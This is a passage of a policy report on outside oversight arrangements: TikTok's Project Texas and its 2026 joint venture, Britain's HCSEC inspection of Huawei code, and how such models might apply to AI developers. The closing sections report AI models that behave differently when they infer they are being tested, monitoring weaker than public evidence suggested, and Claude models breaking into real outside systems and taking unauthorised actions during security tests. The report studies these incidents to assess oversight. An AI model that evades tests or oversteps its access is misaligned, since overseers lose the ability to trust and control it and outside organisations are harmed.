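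Nearly all of this is TikTok's own account, and Presser wrote his declaration to help the company overturn the 2024 law. The hosting and the code centres are probably real, since Oracle would have known if TikTok had made them up. Presser's statement that only TikTok USDS staff could get into the Oracle cloud, with limited exceptions, is harder for an outsider to judge, because checking it would require examining the accounts and permissions.

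*Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024) has the most useful list of what was missing. Matt Perault ran a technology policy centre at the University of North Carolina that was partly funded by TikTok, and he relied entirely on a briefing by two TikTok USDS executives. But the executives acknowledged quite a few gaps.

| Part of the plan | What TikTok said it had done by May 2024 | What was missing |
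|---|---|---|
| Staff | Expanded TikTok USDS from about 700 people in January 2023 to more than 2,000 | A complete human resources department, and government checks on new employees |
| Board | Nominated directors | Government approval, so TikTok USDS had no independent board |
| Data | Moved the American version of TikTok to Oracle's cloud | Deletion of some older American data from foreign servers, and an audit to confirm it |
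| App | Had TikTok USDS and outside firms review updates from abroad | A "sandbox", a layer of Oracle software around the app to monitor it |
| Outside overseers | Brought in Oracle, a data deletion auditor and a cybersecurity auditor | A compliance monitor and an annual compliance auditor |
| Government powers | Gave Oracle the ability to shut the app down by stopping its data flows | A process for telling the government about risks that Oracle found |

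TikTok couldn't fill some of these gaps alone. For example, it couldn't approve its own directors on the government's behalf or make CFIUS accept a monitor's reports. But the government's absence doesn't explain why old data about Americans was still on foreign servers almost two years after TikTok started sending new data to Oracle.

The lack of a reporting process was probably the most serious gap. Under the plan, Oracle would have told the government about suspicious code or data flows, and officials could then have investigated. In practice, Oracle had third-level access (to systems and code) but no agreement specifying whom to warn. The government had plenty of reasons to investigate, but it hadn't signed the agreement and so had no inspection rights under it. Oracle could still have warned officials informally, though TikTok was its customer.

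According to the 2023 handout, Oracle would also compile the app, turning the source code into the program that runs on people's phones, and send it to the app stores. Oracle would then have known that the app on phones came from the code it had inspected. Presser didn't describe Oracle doing this, and said TikTok USDS staff deployed all the software updates. If Oracle wasn't compiling the app by then, it could read every line of code in Maryland and still have to trust TikTok USDS that phones were running the same code.

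TikTok had one legal reason to tell the truth about this. Perault pointed out that it could be liable under the federal law against deceptive business practices if it broke its public promises. But someone would first have had to discover that a promise was false.

### What came out, and who found it

In October 2022 Forbes reported that a team at ByteDance had planned to use TikTok to track the locations of particular Americans. TikTok denied it and pointed out that the app didn't collect precise GPS locations in the United States. That December ByteDance confirmed that employees had accessed journalists' data during an internal investigation. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* treats this as one of the concrete incidents behind American concerns.

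The employees had been looking for the source of leaks. They used journalists' IP addresses, which identify an internet connection and give a rough location, to see whether the journalists had been near ByteDance staff. So TikTok's statement about GPS may well have been accurate, but it didn't address whether ByteDance could track someone by other means.

ByteDance said the people responsible no longer worked there. TikTok has presented such incidents as violations of its policies, while its critics see them as proof that it depended too heavily on its parent. The employees looked up the data in the summer of 2022, before the October cut-off, which gives TikTok some defence. But some older American data stayed outside Oracle's cloud long after October, so the cut-off wouldn't have protected everything.

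A second leak involved Lark, the ByteDance workplace system that TikTok's American staff used to exchange messages and documents with colleagues in China. In May 2023 the New York Times reported, from internal documents, that employees had posted users' driving licences and other personal information in Lark, where staff in China could see them. TikTok called the documents dated and said they didn't reflect its progress under Project Texas. In July 2024 the Justice Department told the appeals court that sensitive data about Americans had ended up on servers in China through Lark.

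Former employees described other ways around the separation. One data scientist told Fortune in April 2024 that in 2022 he had emailed spreadsheets about hundreds of thousands of American users to Beijing about every two weeks. He left TikTok in September 2022, so his account, like the journalists' case, covers the period before the cut-off. Other former staff told Fortune that TikTok's independence was largely cosmetic.

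A Wall Street Journal report from January 2024 is more troubling because it covers the period after TikTok announced Project Texas. According to the newspaper, managers sometimes told staff to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, repeats allegations that ByteDance employees could still see American data and direct staff in the United States. Presser maintained in the declaration, a few months after the Journal's report, that TikTok USDS controlled access. The allegations come partly from anonymous sources, and some former employees may have had grievances. It is hard to know how common the practices were without an inspector who can publish findings.

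Reporters, former employees and ByteDance's own inquiry brought these episodes to public attention. Oracle may also have noticed some of them without saying so, since it had no duty to tell the public. But much of what leaked probably never passed through the points Oracle monitored. It used automated checks and human reviewers to monitor data entering and leaving the TikTok USDS part of its cloud. An employee who was allowed to open a user's record could paste a screenshot of it into Lark, and Oracle's software would treat this as ordinary work.

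David Newman's guarded gate had the same weakness. An overseer could have caught the screenshot only by searching Lark itself or the computers of TikTok USDS staff.

### The joint venture of January 2026

Presser had argued in his declaration that the complete separation the 2024 law required wasn't feasible, because TikTok depended on billions of lines of code that thousands of engineers, some of them in China, had written and maintained. The arrangement that closed in January 2026 is only a partial separation. It puts American users' data, the app's security and content moderation under a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which uses a recommendation algorithm licensed from ByteDance.

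Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each own 15 percent of the venture. Fortune (2025), citing a company memo, reported that ByteDance would keep 19.9 percent and that affiliates of its existing investors would get 30.1 percent. The remaining 5 percent goes to smaller investors, and To Vima lists the Dell Family Office among the new backers. By these figures, ByteDance and affiliates of its existing investors together own half of the venture, so many of the owners also have money in ByteDance. This doesn't mean that China controls half, because many of ByteDance's investors are American or international funds.

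ByteDance also keeps much of the business that makes money. TikTok's existing American companies still run its advertising, marketing and online shopping, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026).

The joint venture kept several parts of Project Texas, although Perault had predicted in 2024 that a buyer would want to drop it because it was expensive and made the app perform worse. Fortune (2026) judged that the new structure largely follows the old plan and differs mainly in who owns it. The table compares the two.

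| | The 2022 proposal | The 2026 joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of TikTok USDS | ByteDance, through TikTok | Mostly American investors; ByteDance has 19.9 percent |
| Board | Directors whom the government approves, with no oversight by ByteDance | Seven members, most of them American, including TikTok's global chief executive |
| Recommendation engine | ByteDance's engineers keep developing it, and others inspect it | ByteDance licenses it, and the venture retrains, tests and updates it |
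| Code review | Oracle and a second inspector, whom CFIUS approves | The venture, "assisted by" Oracle |
| American users' data | In Oracle's cloud | In Oracle's cloud |
| Other outside checks | A compliance monitor and several auditors | Outside experts who review and certify the cybersecurity programme |
| Who reports to the government | The board, Oracle and the other outside overseers, all to CFIUS | Unclear from the published terms |

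The change of ownership is a gain for the government because a majority of the owners now have no obvious reason to obey Beijing, and they can dismiss managers or refuse an update from ByteDance. Since ByteDance doesn't run TikTok USDS now, Newman's worry about trusting it to do so honestly matters less.

In other ways the 2026 terms look looser. Under the 2022 proposal, ByteDance would have had no part in overseeing TikTok USDS. The new board includes TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, as well as Egon Durban of Silver Lake and Kenneth Glueck of Oracle, according to Fredly (2026), in *TikTok forms US majority-owned joint venture to prevent ban*. Chew has only one of the seven votes, but he still runs TikTok's business in the rest of the world. The people who used to vouch for Project Texas now run its successor. Presser is the venture's chief executive, and Will Farrell, who briefed Perault,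 is its head of security.

Outside checks also seem narrower. The venture has promised that outside experts will certify its cybersecurity programme against standards such as those of NIST, the US standards agency, according to IANS's *TikTok forms US joint venture under security order*. Certification would help show whether the venture protects its network from intruders. It might reveal little about whether a ByteDance update quietly changes what Americans see, because the programme could meet every standard even if the venture installed that update itself.

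### Oracle's new position

Oracle, already a supplier to TikTok, now also owns 15 percent of the venture and has an executive on its board. The venture calls Oracle its "trusted security partner". Oracle therefore inspects a company that it partly owns and that rents computing infrastructure from it.

Owning a stake in TikTok could make Oracle a better overseer in some respects. An owner can demand documents that a contractor might have trouble getting, and Oracle would suffer badly if it missed a Chinese influence operation. But if Oracle discovered such an operation first, announcing it could damage both its investment and a large customer, so it would have a strong reason to fix the problem quietly. The 2022 proposal dealt with this partly by adding a second code inspector and making both report to CFIUS.

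Oracle's role in reviewing code may also have shrunk. Under the 2022 plan, code couldn't run until Oracle and another inspector had approved it. According to the announcement on Silver Lake's website, the joint venture is now responsible for reviewing and validating source code, "assisted" by Oracle. That could mean that Oracle's engineers read every update, or that Oracle provides a secure room and some software.

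Critics had objected before the deal closed that it resembled Project Texas. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported these objections in the same week that Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, called Oracle "the great firewall of America". Jim Secreto, who had advised the Treasury on investment security under President Biden, judged the deal a victory for ByteDance in *US president's TikTok deal is a gift to China* (2026). Biden's administration had turned down the 2022 proposal.

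### What retraining can fix

The joint venture's promise to retrain the algorithm is harder for outsiders to assess than its ownership. Presser's declaration explains roughly how the recommendation engine worked in 2024. The engine first gathered a pool of videos, excluding any that TikTok's rules made ineligible. Machine-learning models then scored the videos by predicting how interesting the user would find them, based on signals such as what that person had watched and liked. Other rules filtered out some videos or spread similar ones apart, and staff could promote a few by hand. Presser put these promoted videos at less than 1 percent of American views.

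Suppose someone at ByteDance wanted Americans to see fewer videos about Taiwan. They might have trained the scoring models on doctored data, so that the models learned to score these videos low. Retraining the models on American users' behaviour should weaken that effect, though it might not remove it completely. People can't like videos they never saw, so data from years of a skewed feed could pass on some of the skew.

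But they might instead have added a rule that removed most videos about Taiwan before the scoring began. Retraining the models would not fix that, because the removed videos would never reach them. Someone would have to find the rule in the code, or upload test videos about Taiwan and measure how far they spread compared with similar videos on other subjects. The second method is a fourth-level test, and it could reveal the bias even if nobody understood the code.

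It is also unclear how much the promise changes. TikTok told Perault in 2024 that TikTok USDS staff were already doing all the training that involved protected American data, and doing it inside Oracle's cloud. The 2026 version may cover more of the system or use less foreign data, but the announcement doesn't make clear which models the venture will retrain.

### Senator Markey's questions

On 29 May 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the joint venture and Oracle to ask for details like these. He had opposed the 2024 law as rushed and wanted to keep TikTok online.

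Markey (2026) wrote to the joint venture to ask whether it had finished reviewing the code ByteDance originally licensed to it, which models it would retrain, and whether any data would flow back to ByteDance. He noted that TikTok had an estimated two billion lines of code and that Oracle had once expected a review to take three years, an estimate made public through Newman's declaration. On that estimate, a review started in August 2022 would have ended around August 2025, and engineers would by then have changed much of the code Oracle had read.

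Markey also described how ByteDance could get around a careful review by hiding a change to the algorithm in an urgent security fix sent to the venture. The venture would then have to either release the fix before examining it properly or leave users exposed during the review. He asked what safeguards would apply in such an emergency.

Markey (2026) asked Oracle more basic questions, including whether its employees would read any source code themselves or only check that the joint venture had done so. He asked for the contracts and for answers by 18 June. He wrote that his staff had repeatedly requested briefings and that Oracle had refused to give them further information. Senator Markey's office (2026) adds that President Trump never answered a letter that Markey and two other senators sent in March 2025 about efforts to keep TikTok online.

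This is Markey's account, and Oracle may have briefed government agencies or other members of Congress in private. One senator can't compel a company to answer. But four months after the deal closed, Markey, who sits on the Senate's commerce committee, couldn't find out who was reading the code.

### What officials have said since

The executive branch has been more satisfied. In July 2026 government lawyers concluded that federal agencies could use TikTok again. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the decision because ByteDance still owned 19.9 percent and the app was the same. In August the White House lifted its ban on TikTok on government devices. The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026) reports that the Justice Department said the American business was independent of ByteDance and had updated its algorithms.

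The value of that statement depends on the evidence behind it. If government engineers examined the retrained models, or Oracle did so and gave the department its results, the statement would rest on third-level access or better and could be the best assurance anyone has given about the joint venture. If the department relied on what the venture told it, the statement would be first-level evidence, like Presser's declaration two years earlier, and could add almost nothing.

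One form of federal oversight of TikTok may have ended that same month. The Justice Department settled child-safety claims against the company for $400 million, and Raw Story's *Insiders blow lid off 'sweetheart' deal TikTok reached with Trump DOJ* (2026) reports that the settlement also removed a federal monitoring requirement. Because the public claims concerned children, the monitoring may have had little to do with ByteDance's influence or with who could see Americans' data.

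## What Britain's inspection centre found in Huawei's code

Oracle had no duty to tell the public what it found in TikTok's code. In Britain, inspectors spent a decade examining equipment made by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and a government-led board published their main findings every year from 2015 to 2021.

Huawei became a major supplier in Britain after BT chose it for a network upgrade in 2004. It later won contracts with most other big phone and broadband companies. An attacker who got into this equipment might be able to read people's traffic or stop a network from working. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed on ways to manage the risk, and that November the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

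### Inspectors on Huawei's payroll

Huawei owned the centre, paid all its costs and employed its staff. But the centre's main duty was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over the government's side of the arrangement.

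All the inspectors needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for it. Three recruits failed to get clearance in 2017 and had to leave. The centre's managing director in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that the centre's staff could be independent enough as Huawei employees. It wanted GCHQ to employ them, or at least to oversee them more closely. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, reviewed the centre in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) and recommended that the staff stay with Huawei. He argued that this was the best way to keep their full access to Huawei's code, equipment and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have made access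 harder for outsiders. GCHQ would instead chair the panel that picked the centre's senior staff, and a new board would oversee the centre.

### What the Oversight Board added

The Oversight Board started work in 2014 under GCHQ's head of cyber security. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members included government officials and representatives of BT and Vodafone. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

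The board commissioned two checks each year. GCHQ, and later the NCSC, assessed whether the inspectors were technically competent. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, including whether it controlled its own budget and hiring and received code on time. The firm reported no major concerns, but its audit didn't cover the quality of the inspections or who could get into the centre's computers.

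The audit for 2019 found some lapses. Huawei had received three of the centre's reports before the NCSC or the phone companies did, though all three concerned low-impact problems. It had also been late in meeting eight of 57 requests for hardware and software, and one of these delays held up a review.

### What the inspectors did and found

Each year the NCSC, the phone companies and the centre agreed which products to examine, and the NCSC approved the final list. The aim was to inspect every relevant product at least once every two years. A "product evaluation" generally tested equipment in isolation, while a "solution evaluation" tested how products worked together in a particular phone company's network. The centre had room to build representative networks for solution evaluations. Reading Huawei's code gave the inspectors third-level access on the four-level scale, and running their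 own tests gave them fourth-level access.

| Year of work | Product evaluations completed | Solution evaluations completed | The board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance |
| 2020, during the pandemic | 24 | 5 | No overall improvement in quality |

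In 2018 the centre, which had a staff of 38, reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the phone companies. Many were basic, such as default passwords, weak encryption and code that let an outsider's message overflow the memory set aside for it. The number rose significantly in 2019, which the NCSC attributed to better inspection and a few badly written components, so the count doesn't reliably show whether Huawei's code was getting worse.

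The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) contains the most detailed evidence. It compares two releases of the software in Huawei's 4G base station, which connects phones to the network by radio. One test concerned OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code that many companies build into their products. It makes sense to keep one up-to-date copy, so that a single fix repairs the whole product. The older release contained 70 full copies of four different versions, plus 304 partial copies of 14 versions.

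The newer release was a real improvement, with six full copies of OpenSSL and 17 partial ones. But it still appeared to contain ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some disclosed as early as 2006, which anyone could have looked up and tried to exploit.

The inspectors also counted how often the program used unsafe functions for copying data. These functions don't check that the data will fit in the space available, so they may write over whatever comes next in memory. Huawei's own rules prohibited unsafe functions, but they made up about 11 percent of the direct uses in one common family of functions and 22 percent in another.

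In some places, Huawei's developers had written an instruction that replaced a safe function with an unsafe one when the program was built. Someone reading the rest of the source code would see the safe function's name and could easily assume the problem had gone. The NCSC thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

Officials found another problem on a visit to Shanghai in June 2018. Huawei presented its process for managing software components, with some evidence that staff followed it. The NCSC then chose OpenSSL as a test case and had queries run on Huawei's live development database. The results showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of versions of OpenSSL, including unsupported ones with known vulnerabilities. The presentation alone would have left the officials with a much better impression of Huawei.

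### Matching the inspected code to the running code

All this reading was useful only if the code in Banbury was the code in the network. To check, the inspectors used a method called binary equivalence. For a base station, it would work like this:

1. Huawei's programmers write source code, which people can read.
2. Software tools turn it into a binary, the machine instructions that the base station runs. People find binaries much harder to read.
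3. Huawei gives the centre the source code and the build environment, which consists of the tools and settings that produced the binary.
4. The centre uses these to build its own binary.
5. The centre compares its binary with the official release that Huawei built in China. They don't have to be identical, but the inspectors must be able to explain any differences. A different date stamp would be harmless, but an extra way to log in would not.
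6. The centre confirms that the phone company has installed this same release.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been extracting and sending only the source code for the features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide all the code, and finished resending it in 2017. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The inspectors had therefore spent years assessing products with only part of their code.

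Having the full code still wasn't enough, because Huawei couldn't reliably build the same binary from it twice. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of its outdated tools could produce different results from the same code. In a pilot, Huawei and the centre tried to fix this in four products. They succeeded with one by early 2018, but no British company could install that version because it depended on software their networks didn't have.

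The centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, eight years after its first attempt. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was doing the work as a special project for Britain and not as a normal part of making software. Verification also shows only that a program matches its source code, which may still be badly written.

### Why the board gave only "limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in 2015 that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security, and it repeated that conclusion in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). A year later it could give only limited assurance. It couldn't trace the inspected code to the equipment in use. It had also learned that many products relied on another company's operating system. Normal support for that system would end in 2020, often years before Huawei planned to retire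 the products.

The board already knew about the incomplete code when it gave its favourable verdict in 2017. So the change in 2018 probably had more to do with what the inspectors had learned about Huawei's engineering than with any sudden decline in its quality.

In 2019 the board kept its verdict because Huawei had made no material progress and had no credible plan for repairs. It added that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. Its doubts were about the long term, when Huawei would keep releasing software that the centre hadn't examined.

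Even limited assurance depended on the inspectors' knowledge of the existing equipment. The inspectors in Banbury understood its flaws fairly well, so the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair it in an emergency, but it couldn't do that for a product they had never seen.

### Poor engineering and back doors

The NCSC said it didn't believe the defects were the result of Chinese state interference. Guo Ping, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, went further in Huawei (2019) and presented the board's report as confirmation that Huawei's technology had no back doors, which are hidden ways into a system put there deliberately. But the NCSC was commenting only on the defects the inspectors had found, and had not said there was nothing else to find.

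The difference matters because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a mistake. Suppose a programmer leaves out the check on a message's length, so that an attacker can take over the base station by sending a very long message. The code would be the same whether the programmer was careless or following orders. An investigator would need evidence from outside the code, such as an email, to tell which it was. David Newman had a similar worry about judging the purpose of TikTok's data transfers.

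Poor engineering also makes a back door easier to hide. If the centre had found 300 flaws, three quarters of the total, another 100 would remain, and one deliberate flaw among them would be hard to spot. To rule out a back door, the inspectors would have to examine all the code and hardware and confirm that both matched what the phone companies had installed. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four companies.

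The government had a problem whatever Huawei's intentions, because criminals or a hostile state could exploit even an accidental flaw if they found it and could reach the equipment.

Nobody could repair a flaw without telling Huawei about it, which would be a problem if Huawei were hostile. The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In 2019, however, Huawei had to wait for the full details of one nationally significant vulnerability while British organisations worked out how to protect themselves.

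### Huawei's promises and repairs

Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* said that the company had a high-level plan. The oversight board called the $2 billion a proposed budget for activities that Huawei hadn't yet specified, and pointed out that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement.

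The board had already tested Huawei's ability to plan by asking how it would fix just the 4G base station. Huawei's answer in October 2018 mostly described its existing processes and what they were supposed to achieve. Huawei got four more weeks but made no substantive progress.

A worse example came the next year, when the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei patched them on time, but the repair added a command that could switch off other layers of protection, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. The product had already gone through Huawei's improvement programme.

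Huawei did better in 2020, when it effectively fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). By that December, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced about half of the circuit boards with the outdated operating system. A quarter still needed attention, and the rest had reached the end of their supported lives.

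Even so, the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during 2020. Huawei had become good at fixing the problems that inspectors pointed out, but the inspectors kept finding new ones of the same kind.

### Removal from 5G and the fate of the centre

In January 2020 the government was still willing to let phone companies use Huawei equipment within limits, provided the centre continued its work. On 14 July the government announced that the companies must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

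The government's stated reason was a change in American sanctions in May 2020, which restricted Huawei's access to foreign-made components that relied on American technology. The NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer give enough assurance about some products. Huawei had already begun to replace American parts, and the centre expected that checking the new hardware would take more effort and might limit how many products it could cover. The government didn't claim to have found a back door, and the Oversight Board had no input into the decision.

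American sanctions also made it harder for the centre to buy some testing tools, because it was part of Huawei's British company. In November 2020 it moved into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly. In its June 2021 report, the board expected phone companies to submit far fewer new products, but the NCSC still considered the centre essential for managing the equipment already in use. It is unclear how much the centre has inspected since then.

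British ministers have meanwhile sought broader powers over suppliers. Late amendments to a cybersecurity bill would let them restrict risky technology providers, Townsend (2026) reported in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*.

### Why the public knows so much about this case

Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called that year's findings the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security that any government had made. Years of access made much of this detail possible. A visiting auditor could have counted the copies of OpenSSL in one release, but the centre's specialists could also compare releases and check whether Huawei had kept its promises. They built their own code-scanning tools because Huawei's products were too large to read line by line.

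The NCSC had enough expertise to judge the inspectors' work, and it sent its own engineers to China to question Huawei's engineers. CFIUS agencies often have far less basis for judging a monitor's report that a company's controls are working.

The reports are also credible because every member of the board, including Huawei's representatives, approved the text each year. Huawei could have objected if the figures were wrong, and it had strong commercial reasons to do so. From the first report onwards, the board repeatedly said that it needed no confidential annex.

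But the arrangement depended on Huawei's cooperation. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and Huawei was late in renewing the letter that gave the director authority over the centre's money and staff. The board could publish the failures inspectors found, but it had no authority to stop phone companies from buying more of the equipment. GCHQ had first demanded proper control of code and build tools in 2010, and the inspectors were still finding serious failures eight years later.

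## Drawing up such an agreement for an AI developer

Leading AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine them, mostly on terms the companies set. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during training. Amodei compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't opt out.

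### Proposals that borrow from older systems

Some proposals cite CFIUS, mainly for its structure as a committee of agencies. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, a US policy proposal, suggests that a similar committee could coordinate oversight of advanced AI and draw on each agency's specialists. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, lists a CFIUS-like body as one option for a licensing system and suggests that fees on the companies could fund the regulator.

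The proposal closest to a facility clearance comes from the research organisation RAND, which drew lessons from existing American security regimes. In one of its models, the government would authorise AI developers for federal use, so a company that neglected security could lose the government as a customer. RAND's other models are government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with more government help.

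The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the law should regulate large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. A CFIUS-style agreement would fit that approach because it binds a company whatever it builds next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes private auditors, because companies shouldn't audit themselves and governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the auditing. CFIUS uses outside monitors for much the same reason.

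Industry leaders have proposed their own forms of oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body modelled on the one that American stockbrokers fund and a federal regulator supervises. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan based on the same body in July 2026. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal oversight in June, and eight days later Anthropic proposed government testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's.

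The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessing. An agreement with one developer would have the same problem, because a monitor can't check a threshold that nobody has defined.

Paul Christiano's position at OpenAI is probably the closest thing to a security director at an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation put him on its board and on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He has evaluated advanced models as an adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, so he should be better placed than most directors to question engineers. But the foundation chose him, not the government, and he is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business.

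### How an AI developer differs from a foreign-owned firm

FOCI directors protect a firm from its foreign owner. At an AI developer, the danger may come from the managers, who might skip a test to release a model before a rival does. Approved directors would then have to restrain the same managers who prepare the board's papers.

The danger could also come from a model, without anyone at the company intending harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A rule against hacking by employees wouldn't have covered these cases.

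Inspectors can't read a model the way the inspectors in Banbury read Huawei's code. A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and these contain no lines of code to check for flaws like Huawei's unsafe functions. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but not nearly enough to rule out a hidden tendency. Inspectors can still read the ordinary software that trains, runs and monitors the model, and AI tools can help them do so.

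Testing is the obvious alternative, but a model may behave differently in a test than it does at work. Unlike a base station, a model might infer that it is being tested, for example from an implausible company name or a password left conveniently in view. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In March 2026 it was the main point on which METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disagreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

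### What outside reviewers have seen so far

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider's conclusions depend on access. METR (2026) reports that, for the March review, Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version of the company's report and answered more than two dozen questions. This was mostly first-level access, meaning access to the company's own account, although METR had also run its own tests of the model. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report.

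METR also ran a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

The October review covered misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring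 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The private version therefore changed what the reviewers believed, but Anthropic had written that version too. The reviewers couldn't conclude that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

METR had more information in November because it received extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in addition to the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

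*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone who read only the public version could have thought the speed-up was well below the threshold.

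Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions, as the terms allowed. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain, so better access did not settle the question of acceleration even for the people who had it.

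Preparing for outside reviewers can also uncover incidents a developer has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, for unauthorised intrusions. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set the search had missed, which contained the fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR might never have known about the missing set if Anthropic had left it out.

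Anthropic has since gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

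The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs models itself, which is fourth-level access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with the model's cyber safeguards off. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic believes that this incident and three of the intrusions described above reflect a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

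The institute could see what Claude Mythos 5 did under those conditions, but couldn't tell from that how often the model would do the same in ordinary use with its safeguards on.

The institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about an eighth of the institute's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the executive order behind the framework sets up a classified benchmark. Developers that take part give the government any model that meets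 the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners.

American officials can therefore measure whether a model is good at hacking, but that test reveals little about whether the model would hack when nobody asked it to. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government hadn't published the framework by September, so outsiders can't judge even the hacking results.

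### A draft for an imagined developer

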